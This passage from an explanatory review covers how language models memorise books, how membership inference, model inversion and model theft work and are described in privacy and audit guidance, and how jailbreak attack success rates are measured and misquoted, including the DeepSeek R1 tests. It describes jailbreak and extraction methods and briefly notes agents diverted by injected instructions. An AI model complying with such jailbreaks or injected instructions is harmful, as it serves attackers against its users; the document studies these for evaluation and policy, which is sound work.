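| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The table does not rank the models by safety, because the researchers used different settings for each model, choosing those that extracted the most text. They warn against using the results to compare the models' overall risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% is a poor measure of how much of the book it had memorised. When the researchers started from later chapters, they could extract different passages.

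*Harry Potter* was again unusual. The team tried eleven books still in copyright, and most of its experiments extracted 10% or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*. As a negative control, the team tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and could not get any model to begin reproducing it.

The claim that "AI chatbots can recite whole copyrighted novels" would have been true of one model and two books in autumn 2025. The models tested are now well behind the current ones, and Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface by the end of November 2025. The opposite claim, that commercial safeguards prevent this kind of copying, was less accurate, because the researchers extracted most of a novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 without a jailbreak and for less than $10.

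### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, extracted text from books without putting any passage from them in the prompt. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of 81 books not in the fine-tuning data. The abstract reports that the models reproduced "up to 85-90%" of some books, with single passages of more than 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced text by more than 30 other authors.

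A 460-word match is strong evidence of memorisation, but the 85–90% figure depends on much shorter matches. The researchers divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and generated 100 completions for each. They counted a word of the book as covered if it fell within any match of at least five words. For a typical novel, this means searching about a hundred novels' worth of output for matches short enough to arise easily by chance.

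A. Feder Cooper, a lead author of both book studies described above, raised this objection in September 2026, after people involved in lawsuits asked about using the paper as evidence. Cooper pointed out that in 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, the paper reported 20–51% coverage even though no single completion reproduced more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was meant to expand.

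Cooper also argued that the prompts could leak the answer. The summaries were about half as long as the excerpts and kept their names and order of events. If a summary describes "a girl called Anna, who has sold her bicycle and walks home through the rain", a capable model might write "Anna walked home through the rain" and match six words of the book without having memorised them. Liu and colleagues removed matches of five or more words that also appeared in the summary, but this match would remain because the summary has "walks" instead of "walked".

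The third objection concerned cost, which the paper did not report. Generating 100 completions for every excerpt of 81 books on each of three models produces about 24,300 books' worth of text. Cooper estimated that the GPT-4o part alone cost around $11,500, or about $140 per book. For that price, a user would get scattered fragments and would need the original book to write the summaries and put the fragments in order.

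The effort that extraction requires matters because of how the paper describes the harm to authors. Liu and colleagues ask what would follow if users could extract substantial portions "with little effort", and "why comply with a paywall" if a prompt can deliver the content. These questions are hypothetical, and the experiments don't show that extraction takes little effort. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026), a post from an organisation of authors, quotes the passage at length. A reader who has not seen the method could easily mistake the hypothetical for a finding.

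Liu and colleagues did not respond to Cooper by name in their November 2026 revision, but it includes two checks that bear on the objections. One compared books with text the models had generated for unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1%, against 35.2% when they fine-tuned and tested on the same author and 48.5% when they tested on other authors. Chance therefore can't easily explain the whole effect. But the 11.1% figure also means that coverage of around 10% is no evidence of memorisation, and GPT-4o averaged only 7.4% before fine-tuning.

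This check doesn't settle the question of leakage, because a summary of one book contains few of the names and events of another. The other check addresses leakage more directly. For each excerpt, Liu and colleagues compared the longest match with how closely the summary resembled the original, and found almost no correlation. That makes leakage an unlikely explanation for the long matches, but it is weaker evidence about the many short ones that contribute to coverage. A more convincing test would repeat the procedure on books published after the models' training, as Cooper had suggested.

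Two other claims in the paper are easy to misstate. The introduction reports that 90% of the extracted passages longer than 150 words do not appear in two large collections of web text, which supports the suspicion that developers trained on pirated books. That figure counts a passage as missing unless its capitals and punctuation match exactly. When the researchers ignored capitals and punctuation, only about 13% were missing. The abstract says that recent US rulings "conditioned favorable outcomes on the adequacy of measures preventing reproduction". The paper's legal discussion is more cautious, and describes a key factor in two 2025 rulings, on Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, as "the absence of evidence" that the models' outputs reproduced the source works.

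### Is a memorised work a copy?

Developers have denied that their models hold copies of training data. In 2023 Google told the US Copyright Office that "there is no copy of the training data" in a model. If this meant that nobody could recover training text from a model's weights, the GPT-2 experiment had already refuted it. The legal claim is harder to judge because lawyers disagree about whether memorised text is a copy.

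Two European courts reached different results in November 2025. A German court found, in the music rights society GEMA's case against OpenAI over song lyrics, that both the memorised text inside a model and the text it outputs can be infringing copies. The English High Court rejected Getty's copyright claim over the Stable Diffusion model. Liu and colleagues quote the court's reasoning that the model "does not itself store the data on which it was trained". Both were first-instance rulings, and Ahmed and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the German one was under appeal.

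The rulings concerned different laws, models and works, so they conflict less than they appear to. The German court had evidence that simple prompts produced the lyrics. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) reports that Getty's team had obtained images bearing the agency's trademark by imitating the exact style of its captions. Citing the German case to show that every model is a copy of its training data goes beyond what the court decided. The English ruling can't be used to show that Stable Diffusion memorised nothing, because researchers had already recovered 109 of its training images.

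Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann have made the main argument for treating a model as a copy. US law defines a copy as a material object from which people can perceive or reproduce a work, if necessary with a machine. They argue that a model may meet this definition if someone can reconstruct a substantial part of a book from it nearly word for word. On this view, it matters little that the model encodes the text as numbers, because a music file also encodes a song as numbers.

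Haviv and colleagues reply that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. They argue that anyone can play a music file with standard software, whereas an extraction attack is unreliable and depends on what the attacker already has. They compare a model to an encrypted document that nobody has the key to. Such a document contains all the information in the original but arguably isn't a copy. They also stress the role of the user who writes the prompt, and note that copyright does not protect facts or ideas, which a model may also memorise. They think courts and auditors should assess a model's outputs instead of the contents of its weights.

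The encryption analogy is most persuasive when the attacker has to supply a lot of information. It fits *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* fairly well, because the "key" was a detailed summary of every excerpt. It fits the extraction of *Harry Potter* from Llama badly, because anyone could guess the opening words of the first chapter. Even a court that agreed with Haviv and colleagues that ease of retrieval is important might therefore find that Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of this book.

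Whether a model is a copy matters even if no user ever extracts anything. If it is, a company that publishes the model's weights may be distributing every book the model has memorised, with US statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work. Liu and colleagues add that courts could then hear claims wherever the company offers the model, even if the company trained it in a country that allows such training. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor who has represented Meta and Stability AI, co-wrote the 2025 study of open-weight models. When interviewed for The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), he was not sure whether a model contains a copy of a book or only "a set of instructions that allows us to create a copy on the fly".

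## Membership inference, model inversion and model theft in privacy and audit guidance

Data protection law, much like the copyright cases, raises the question of whether a model contains the records it learned from. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the answer can determine whether a company that merely stores or runs a model has duties towards the people in its training data. Regulators have looked for evidence in research on membership inference and model inversion, and guidance for auditors often adds model theft.

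### What each attack yields

Membership inference estimates how likely it is that a record the attacker already has was in a model's training data. Comparing the model's error on that record with a threshold can work because models tend to make smaller errors on their training data. In 2017 Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced a more elaborate version, in which the attacker trains "shadow" models that imitate the target. The attacker knows which records went into the shadow models, and can therefore use them to learn how a model's answers differ between records it was trained on and records it wasn't. The 2024 survey *Security and Privacy Challenges of Large Language Models* warns that such attacks often rest on the "highly optimistic and arguably unrealistic assumption" that the attacker knows the distribution of the target's training data.

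Model inversion yields an estimated feature of a person or category. In 2015 Matt Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructed faces from a facial recognition model by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting it, guided by the model's confidence scores. Each category in a facial recognition model is one person, so a typical image of the category resembles that person. The same method applied to a model that sorts cats from dogs would produce a generic cat. IBM's *What is adversarial machine learning?* introduces inversion as a way to "reverse-engineer actual data", which is too strong. It then correctly describes the 2015 results as "images approximating the real faces".

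Model theft produces a working copy of the model. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues recovered the parameters of models on two commercial services, BigML and Amazon, by solving equations. A simple model might multiply each of 20 inputs by a weight, add a constant and convert the total into a confidence score. It has 21 unknown numbers, and each exact score gives one equation, so 21 suitable queries are enough to find them. Someone copying a large language model through its interface would instead train another model on its answers, which creates an imitation with different weights.

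Since "model extraction" is another name for this last attack, a warning about "extraction risk" could concern either data or a model. The EU's AI Act uses an even broader label, "confidentiality attacks". The four attacks compare as follows:

| Attack | What the attacker gets | Main victim | A control that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | Passages of training data | People or authors in the data | Removing sensitive records before training |
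| Membership inference | A score for whether a known record was in the data | The person in the record | Differential privacy |
| Model inversion | An estimated feature or a typical image | The person or group it depicts | Withholding confidence scores |
| Model theft | A copy of the weights or behaviour | The model's owner | Restricting access to the weights; watching for heavy querying |

Some controls, such as query limits, work against several attacks. But removing all customer records from the training data leaves the model just as easy to copy, and a company that secures its model's weights may still leak customer data through its chatbot.

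### What a 60% accurate test proves

Suppose a membership inference test flags 60% of the records that were in a model's training data and wrongly flags 40% of those that were not. On a sample split evenly between the two, it is right 60% of the time. An investigator then runs it on 100,000 customer records, of which 100 were in the training data. The test flags 60 of those 100 and 39,960 of the other 99,900, so only 60 of the 40,020 flagged records, or 0.15%, were in the training data. A record picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being in the training data, so a flag raises the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 667.

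Other tests with the same accuracy can be much more useful. On a balanced sample, 60% accuracy means only that the share of members flagged exceeds the share of non-members flagged by 20 percentage points. A test that flags 20.1% of members and 0.1% of non-members also has 60% accuracy. On the same 100,000 records, it would flag about 20 members and 100 non-members, so about 17% of its flags would be correct. A privacy report that gives only the accuracy omits the false-alarm rate, which matters most to anyone acting on a flag.

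### Membership tests on large language models

Many membership tests on large language models have performed little better than chance. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. Developers train these models on enormous datasets, often in a single pass, so one document may have little effect on the model. Texts inside and outside the training data can also be very similar. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that membership itself is ambiguous, because a text outside the training data may largely repeat one inside it, and a reworded medical letter may keep the patient's private information without matching the original.

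Several papers nevertheless reported successful membership inference tests, but their test sets were flawed. Researchers often assembled the members and non-members after the model's training, for example by using older texts as members and newer ones as non-members. A test could then score well by recognising when each text was written, without using the model at all. For instance, an article reporting the result of a 2024 election can't have been in a model's 2023 training data. *SoK* (2024), a review from researchers at Imperial College London and Sense Street, examined six such datasets with a classifier that used only the words in each text, without querying the model. It found strong differences between members and non-members in all six.

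Wang, Wang and colleagues note in *CheckMIABench* (2026) that "blind" methods with no access to the model can far outperform published attacks on the same benchmarks. They instead use a copy of the model saved partway through training, and compare data it had already seen with data used later in training. Both sets come from the same distribution, so the date no longer reveals which data the saved copy had seen. Researchers were still working on the measurements in late 2026. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is another benchmark designed to control for confounders, and *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) calls for broader benchmarks in place of the usual metrics.

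It would also be wrong to report that membership inference never works on language models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that a strong attack, LiRA, could easily beat random guessing on pre-trained language models. But LiRA requires the attacker to train several reference models, and pre-training even one is often too expensive for researchers.

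Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that existing methods can work when they combine evidence from many documents. For example, a test might flag 60% of members and 40% of non-members. If it were run on 101 documents that were either all in the training data or all absent, and its errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. Combining evidence could help a newspaper with a large archive, but not a patient with one record.

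Small models trained on few records are more exposed to membership inference. *Why Shadow AI is a Forensic Nightmare* (Jensen, 2026), an article for the security association ISC2, describes tests on models trained with synthetic personal data. Models trained on more than several thousand records leaked modestly, but attacks succeeded substantially more often as the number of records fell towards a few hundred. The article gives no rates, but it accurately describes the attack as determining whether "this specific person's record" was used in training, and it specifies that the higher risk applies to small datasets. A manager who read only the research on language models could wrongly dismiss the risk to a small in-house model that predicts which customers will default.

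### The UK Information Commissioner's guidance

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes membership inference and model inversion in its guidance on AI. Some of the wording comes from a 2019 post, *Privacy attacks on AI models*, so it predates the research on large language models. The current page, *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?*, gives the example of a model trained on hospital records. The ICO correctly explains that membership inference "would not reveal any individual's data from the training data set itself", but could reveal that someone had visited the hospital. It also correctly states that the risk is lower when the training data covers many people from the general population.

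The ICO also writes that if someone was in the training data, "the model will be disproportionately confident in a prediction about that person". This is a reasonable simplification for a small model that has overfitted, meaning it has learned the details of particular examples instead of general patterns. It is a distortion for a compliance officer assessing a large language model, because it implies that membership tests are reliable on such models.

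The ICO reports that human reviewers could match faces reconstructed by model inversion to people in the training data "with 95% accuracy". It includes the important conditions that the faces were imperfect and that the model returned names and confidence scores. Restating the figure as "95% accurate images" would be wrong because it measures how accurately reviewers matched the faces.

The ICO's other example is less convincing. Attackers who knew some demographic details about patients inferred their genetic markers from a model that recommended doses of a blood-thinning drug. The ICO says inversion goes beyond "generic inferences about individuals with similar characteristics", but doesn't compare the results with those for patients outside the training data. Any good dosing model has to reflect how genes affect the dose, so it might allow similar guesses about those patients too. Without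 that comparison, a reader can't tell how much the attack depended on the patients' own records being in the training data.

The guidance changes again in the ICO's audit checklist, *Information security and integrity*, where one control covers "privacy attacks on AI models through model inversion, membership inference or adversarial examples". The guidance had introduced adversarial examples, such as altered road signs, among "other potential novel AI security risks", separate from the accidental exposure of personal data. The checklist's measures include query limits and access restrictions, but no test of whether an altered input causes the model to make an error. Grouping adversarial examples with privacy attacks is therefore a distortion, because an auditor could pass a system on this control even if it misclassified every altered image. The checklist also includes measures to ensure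 that models are not vulnerable through overfitting, but omits the guidance's warning that models can be vulnerable without overfitting.

### The Hamburg paper

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the ICO. The ICO had written that inversion and membership inference "show that AI models can inadvertently contain personal data". The commissioner argued that "no personal data is stored in LLMs" and that these two attacks "do not make any statement about the possible storage of data".

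Both descriptions of the attacks go too far. If a membership test works, the model must behave differently because it was trained on the record, so its weights carry some trace of that record. But the trace may be enough only to show whether a record the attacker supplied was in the training data.

The commissioner's main argument is about how models represent text. A model breaks the name "Mia Müller" into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how likely each fragment is to follow others. None of the fragments identifies anyone, and the commissioner contrasts them with identifiers that the EU's top court has treated as personal data, such as vehicle identification numbers, whose function is to point to a particular person or object. Taken alone, this argument would also imply that an ordinary text file contains no personal data, because its letters don't identify anyone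 either. The commissioner could reply that a file preserves the whole text, while a model's training data "can never be fully reconstructed". But privacy law protects individuals, and one recoverable record may be enough to harm somebody.

A second argument is that extraction takes disproportionate effort. Under EU case law, information is personal data only if someone could identify the person by lawful means that don't require disproportionate time, cost and labour. A well-known attack on ChatGPT cost $200, but the commissioner points out, as others might not, that this covered only the queries and not the researchers' expertise or the work of comparing the outputs with nine terabytes of data.

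Elsewhere the paper understates the evidence. It attributes the reproduction of training data to models "optimized for specific tasks through fine-tuning", but the researchers in the GPT-2 experiment, which the commissioner cites, had already recovered training text from a model that had not been fine-tuned. The paper also claims that attackers need the original training data to verify what they have extracted, but the GPT-2 researchers checked passages by searching the internet. This part is a distortion because a company about to deploy a model without fine-tuning could wrongly conclude that extraction doesn't concern it.

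Later restatements presented the legal argument as a scientific result. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) referred to a "controversial finding that AI models don't memorize personal information", though it added that a chatbot might still output such information. *Do AI Programs Store Personal Data?*, a post by the law firm Revision Legal, said that models "do NOT memorize or store personal data" and called this "a factual finding that might be relevant to questions of copyright infringement". The commissioner ran no experiment, accepted that models can reproduce training data, and offered the paper to "stimulate further debate". Both restatements distort the paper, but the law firm's is more serious because it extends the claim to copyright, and the paper's reasoning about what identifies a person has little bearing on whether a model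 contains a copy of a novel.

### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

Five months after the Hamburg paper, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected any blanket rule. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that "AI models trained on personal data cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". The EDPB means that such models are not always anonymous, since its next sentence calls for case-by-case assessment. Read alone, the quoted sentence could also mean that they are never anonymous.

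The EDPB considers a model anonymous if, for every person in its training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even accidentally. Regulators should consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. The EDPB accepts that a public model may need tougher testing than one available only to employees. It also wants developers to document their threat model and record who tested the model, when and how.

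This is an accurate use of the research because it keeps the conditions of each test. The EDPB also warns that passing tests against well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". It is less helpful on the limits of membership inference. It writes that such inference may be possible "in realistic scenarios" and cites eleven references, including *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, but does not discuss the problem named in that title. The two claims are compatible, since an attack can indicate that data was used in training without proving it.

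The opinion also uses "extraction" in its own sense. In a footnote, the EDPB explains that the term particularly covers deducing personal data from the model itself, "with little or no use of the query interfaces". Many researchers extract data by querying a model, which the EDPB mostly covers in the second half of its test. This adaptation is legitimate, but readers need the footnote to understand the term.

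*AI development meets GDPR*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, distorts the EDPB's test by telling readers to assess "the likelihood of model extraction and data extraction". The test is about personal data, but a security manager would take "model extraction" to mean model theft and might test whether competitors could copy the model. Theft is only indirectly relevant, because a thief with the weights could attack them directly to extract personal data.

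William Fry, another law firm, describes membership inference as a method of "extracting personal data". This is imprecise, but it is closer to a simplification than a distortion, because a developer who relied on it would still test for an attack that the EDPB lists. Michalsons, a compliance firm, is more misleading when it writes that the attacker's goal "is to access the person's personal information", because the attacker usually has that information already.

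The EDPB's secretariat also shortened the test. Its webinar slides, EDPB (2025), say that a model can be anonymous if it is "very unlikely" that anyone could extract personal data or obtain it through queries. This summary works as an introduction, but a developer choosing a pass threshold needs the original test's reference to any individual. If a model exposes ten people out of a million, those ten are not anonymous even though the average risk is only one in 100,000.

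### Model theft in audit material

*Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a white paper from ISACA, an international association for IT auditors, has no section on attacks. An ISACA blog post updated in May 2025 discusses protecting models only in terms of controlling access to stored files. It recommends giving each employee the minimum access needed and reviewing these permissions regularly. These measures help prevent an employee from copying the weights, but they don't stop a customer from copying the model's behaviour through queries, as in the 2016 experiment.

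ISACA's *Combating the Threat of Adversarial Machine Learning to AI Driven Cybersecurity*, an article by an outside contributor, covers copying a model through queries. It defines model extraction as the use of probes "to discover potential vulnerabilities", which describes reconnaissance rather than theft. Its example is better, with an attacker repeatedly querying a company's intrusion detector to build "a near-identical copy of the model" and then using the copy to plan attacks.

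The article is less careful about a real case. It states as fact that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a competing model on answers from OpenAI's models, and calls this a "model extraction incident". The headline of the news story it cites begins "OpenAI Says it has Evidence", so the article presents one company's accusation against a rival as an established theft. Even if the accusation is true, training a smaller model on another's answers doesn't produce a near-identical copy.

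Other training material makes copying a model through queries sound like a break-in. *Day 29 Model Extraction*, a personal study guide, calls the 2016 experiment the "BigML & Amazon ML Breach", although it describes the method as solving equations from the services' responses. IBM's *How red teaming helps safeguard the infrastructure behind AI models* claims that attackers "access and exploit models through API vulnerabilities" (an API is the interface through which other software uses a model). A company that believed this might fix the bugs in its API and consider the model safe, even though the researchers needed only the answers to ordinary queries to copy models.

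BareMetalCyber's *Certified*, one of the independent courses for ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit certificate, correctly explains that a thief can steal a model's files or imitate its behaviour, and warns candidates not to treat model theft as mere "data loss". It then claims that model theft "can also involve extracting sensitive information from the model", which again confuses model theft with the disclosure of data. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a guide from a software security non-profit, avoids this confusion by covering the disclosure of sensitive data and the theft of models in separate sections.

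## Jailbreaks and attack success rates

Papers on privacy attacks report many kinds of result, from a recovered passage to a copied model, but papers on jailbreaks mostly report the attack success rate. This is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that a judge counted as successful. Journalists can put this number in a headline and buyers can rank models by it without knowing anything about the experiment behind it.

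### What the rate measures

Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests, such as one for help with a phishing website. A jailbreaking method disguises each request, perhaps by adding a string of odd characters. The tester sends the disguised request to a model in a particular configuration, which includes the developer's standing instructions and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. A judge then decides whether the answer complies. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help", or another language model. If the tester makes several attempts at each request, they need a rule for combining the results, such as counting the request as a success if any attempt worked.

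An attack success rate depends on the requests, the method, the configuration, the number of attempts, the judge and the rule for combining results. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time per try, the probability that at least one of 50 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. A tester could truthfully report either 1% or 39.5% for the same attack on the same model, depending on whether the rate is per try or per 50 tries.

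A reader can't convert one of these rates into the other without the results for each request. The 39.5% figure is based on every request having the same 1% chance of success on each try. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the other 99 never do, the single-try rate is also 1%, but more tries don't raise the success rate.

### When two rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions researchers draw from them. It treats each rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack would succeed, under stated conditions, on a request drawn from a wider range of harmful requests. A claim that one model is safer than another, or that one jailbreak is more effective, is a claim about these underlying probabilities.

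Such a claim has to meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two probabilities are worth comparing. A doctor would learn little by comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate accurately estimates the probability it is meant to measure.

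A 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues fails the first condition. It compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat model. Huang's method varies the settings that control how the model chooses words, while GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The paper reported success rates of 89% for Huang's method and 31% for GCG. But Huang's method generated 392 answers to each request (eight under each of 49 settings) and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. GCG got a single answer, generated at the end of a 500-step search. With 392 tries, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Huang's method may be better, but we can't tell from these figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that would also give GCG 392 tries, using the strings it produced during its search.

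They then tested how much of the advantage came from repetition. Using 100 requests from Huang's dataset and two Llama 2 chat models, they collected 49 answers to each request under each of the 49 settings, or about 240,000 answers per model. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings, changing only at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random.

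The two rates diverged because randomness spread the successes across more requests. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but a small chance per try is often enough for at least one success in 49 tries. Huang's paper had presented certain settings as making models more vulnerable, but the rerun suggests that they mostly help an attacker who keeps trying.

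The same problem affects a large study by Junjie Chu and colleagues, which compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. They tried each jailbreak about 50 times per request but sent the plain requests, without a jailbreak, only once. On Llama 2 7B chat, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in Chu's study had reached 88% on Llama 2, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges were not identical, so the comparison is approximate. Still, someone who read only the original results would probably overestimate the skill needed to get past this model's training.

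### Harmless requests and mistaken judges

Two attack success rates can count attempts in the same way and still be poor measurements if the requests are not clearly harmful. Chu's study used 160 "harmful" requests, including "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" It reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a category of political activities that OpenAI prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in this category against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for one request, be borderline for seven and be clearly allowed for two. A high rate on such requests may mean only that a model answers reasonable questions.

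Judges also make mistakes, and they may make different mistakes on different models. If a model truly complies with a share α of requests, the expected success rate is

expected rate = (true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

The true positive rate is the share of compliant answers that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Suppose two models each comply with half the requests. On the first, the judge flags 76% of compliant answers and 16% of harmless ones, so the expected measured attack success rate is 46%. On the second, it flags 90% and 30%, so the expected measured rate is 60%. The models are equally safe and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the second model looks considerably worse.

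Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues used two judges to score the same attack on two Anthropic models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. A buyer comparing these rates would have chosen a different model depending on the judge.

### One number from a blog post to a government ban

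The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights, in January 2025. Eleven days later, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Cisco, a networking and security company, published a test of R1's safeguards. They drew their requests from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | DeepSeek R1 at temperature 0 |
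| Attacker access | An automated algorithm that searches for jailbreaks |
| Cost | Less than $50 for the whole assessment |
| Success criterion | The algorithm found a jailbreak for the request, according to automatic refusal detection and human checks |
| Result | 50 of 50 randomly chosen requests (100%) |
| Date | January 2025 |
| Not reported | Attempts per request; whether the answers were accurate or useful |

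Fifty successes in 50 attempts give a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 94.2% on the true success rate. At that rate, the chance of 50 successes in a row is 0.942⁵⁰, or about 5%. The bound applies to requests drawn from HarmBench in the same way, with the same algorithm, settings and judge. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark also uses HarmBench, but with a different procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), it gave R1 a score of 0.47 and xAI's Grok-4 a score of 0.40, where 1 is safest.

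Cisco's own post already described the result loosely. The methods section defines the rate as "the percentage of behaviors for which jailbreaks were found". The summary says R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt", which suggests it never refused anything. Cisco likened its algorithm to an earlier one that tries many wordings and discards those that fail, so R1 may have refused many times before the algorithm found a wording that worked.

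Journalists widened this gap. Fortune (2025) wrote that the researchers used "50 common 'jailbreak' prompts", but the 50 items were harmful requests, and the algorithm had to generate the jailbreaks. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* described "50 separate attacks" and said that R1 failed "on all 50 attempts". A security manager could conclude from either article that any familiar trick works on R1 the first time, which may be true but doesn't follow from the finding.

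Cisco also wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models, which demonstrated at least partial resistance". That resistance was sometimes slight. The algorithm succeeded on 48 of 50 requests (96%) for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 43 (86%) for OpenAI's GPT-4o. If R1 and Llama were equally vulnerable and two of the 100 attacks on them failed, both failures would be on Llama about a quarter of the time by chance. CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its “Safety and Security”* pointed out that R1 was not much worse than these two models. Techzine contrasted R1 with the "robust" guardrails of companies including OpenAI and Google, and said that only Llama came close. Capacity's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* said that rival models' guardrails blocked the prompts, even though it reported attack success rates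 of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The contrast also depends on the attacker's access. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) tested models against attackers who could fine-tune them, and found that the guardrails of GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku were, like R1's, "illusory and easily removed".

The most serious error was to report an attack's success rate as the share of prompts blocked. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, said that GPT-4o "blocked 86 percent of harmful prompts" and put the figure for Google's Gemini at 64 percent. The attack succeeded 86% of the time against GPT-4o, which blocked only 14%. Trade press coverage was enough to catch the mistake. SecurityWeek reported attack success rates of 26% for o1 and between 36% and 96% for the other rivals,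 which rules out the 14% success rate that CSIS's claim implied for GPT-4o. CSIS almost certainly reversed the Gemini figure too. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* had the right percentage but attributed it to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that doesn't exist.

This is a distortion. A policymaker who relied on CSIS would believe that the attack worked on 50 requests for R1 and only seven for GPT-4o, when the correct number for GPT-4o was 43. CSIS then recommended that the president ban DeepSeek under the law Congress had passed to address TikTok.

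The Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025) contains the same reversal in another form. It compares R1's 100% with "GPT-40's 14% attack success rate", and a table headed "Comparative Risk Analysis" lists 36% for Gemini. The council recommended that the state continue to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The reversed numbers can't have caused the original ban, because Tennessee blocked DeepSeek on 30 January, the day before Cisco published its test. The council had other reasons for keeping the ban, including the storage of user data in China and an exposed database of chat histories. These are better reasons to ban state employees from using DeepSeek, because in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so even a correct rate is a poor measure of the risk to an employee who uses the model honestly.

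In August, seven U.S. senators told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter that R1 produced potentially harmful content "at higher rates than peer American models". They cited a newspaper article and gave no rates, attack method or names of the American models. They asked how Lutnick planned to use the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, to investigate the risks of Chinese open models.

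### The government's own tests

CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, in response to the president's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, an updated version of R1, went along with 94% of openly malicious requests that came with a well-known jailbreak, while the US reference models did so for 8%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) points out that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines. The result may therefore not apply to DeepSeek's own app.

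These results support CSIS's broad claim that US models resisted jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek's did, but they don't make its number for GPT-4o correct. CAISI tested newer American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and used a known jailbreak, whereas Cisco had searched for one that worked. Because of these differences, the drop from 86% to 8% doesn't measure American progress, nor does the drop from 100% to 94% show that R1 improved.

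NIST's summary keeps the most important condition, that the requests came with a common jailbreak, but omits the number of requests. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* shortened the finding to 94% against 8% "in jailbreaking tests", which is a fair simplification for most readers. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) accurately reported a separate result, that agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as US ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. This is a form of prompt injection, so the result shouldn't be merged with the jailbreak rate.

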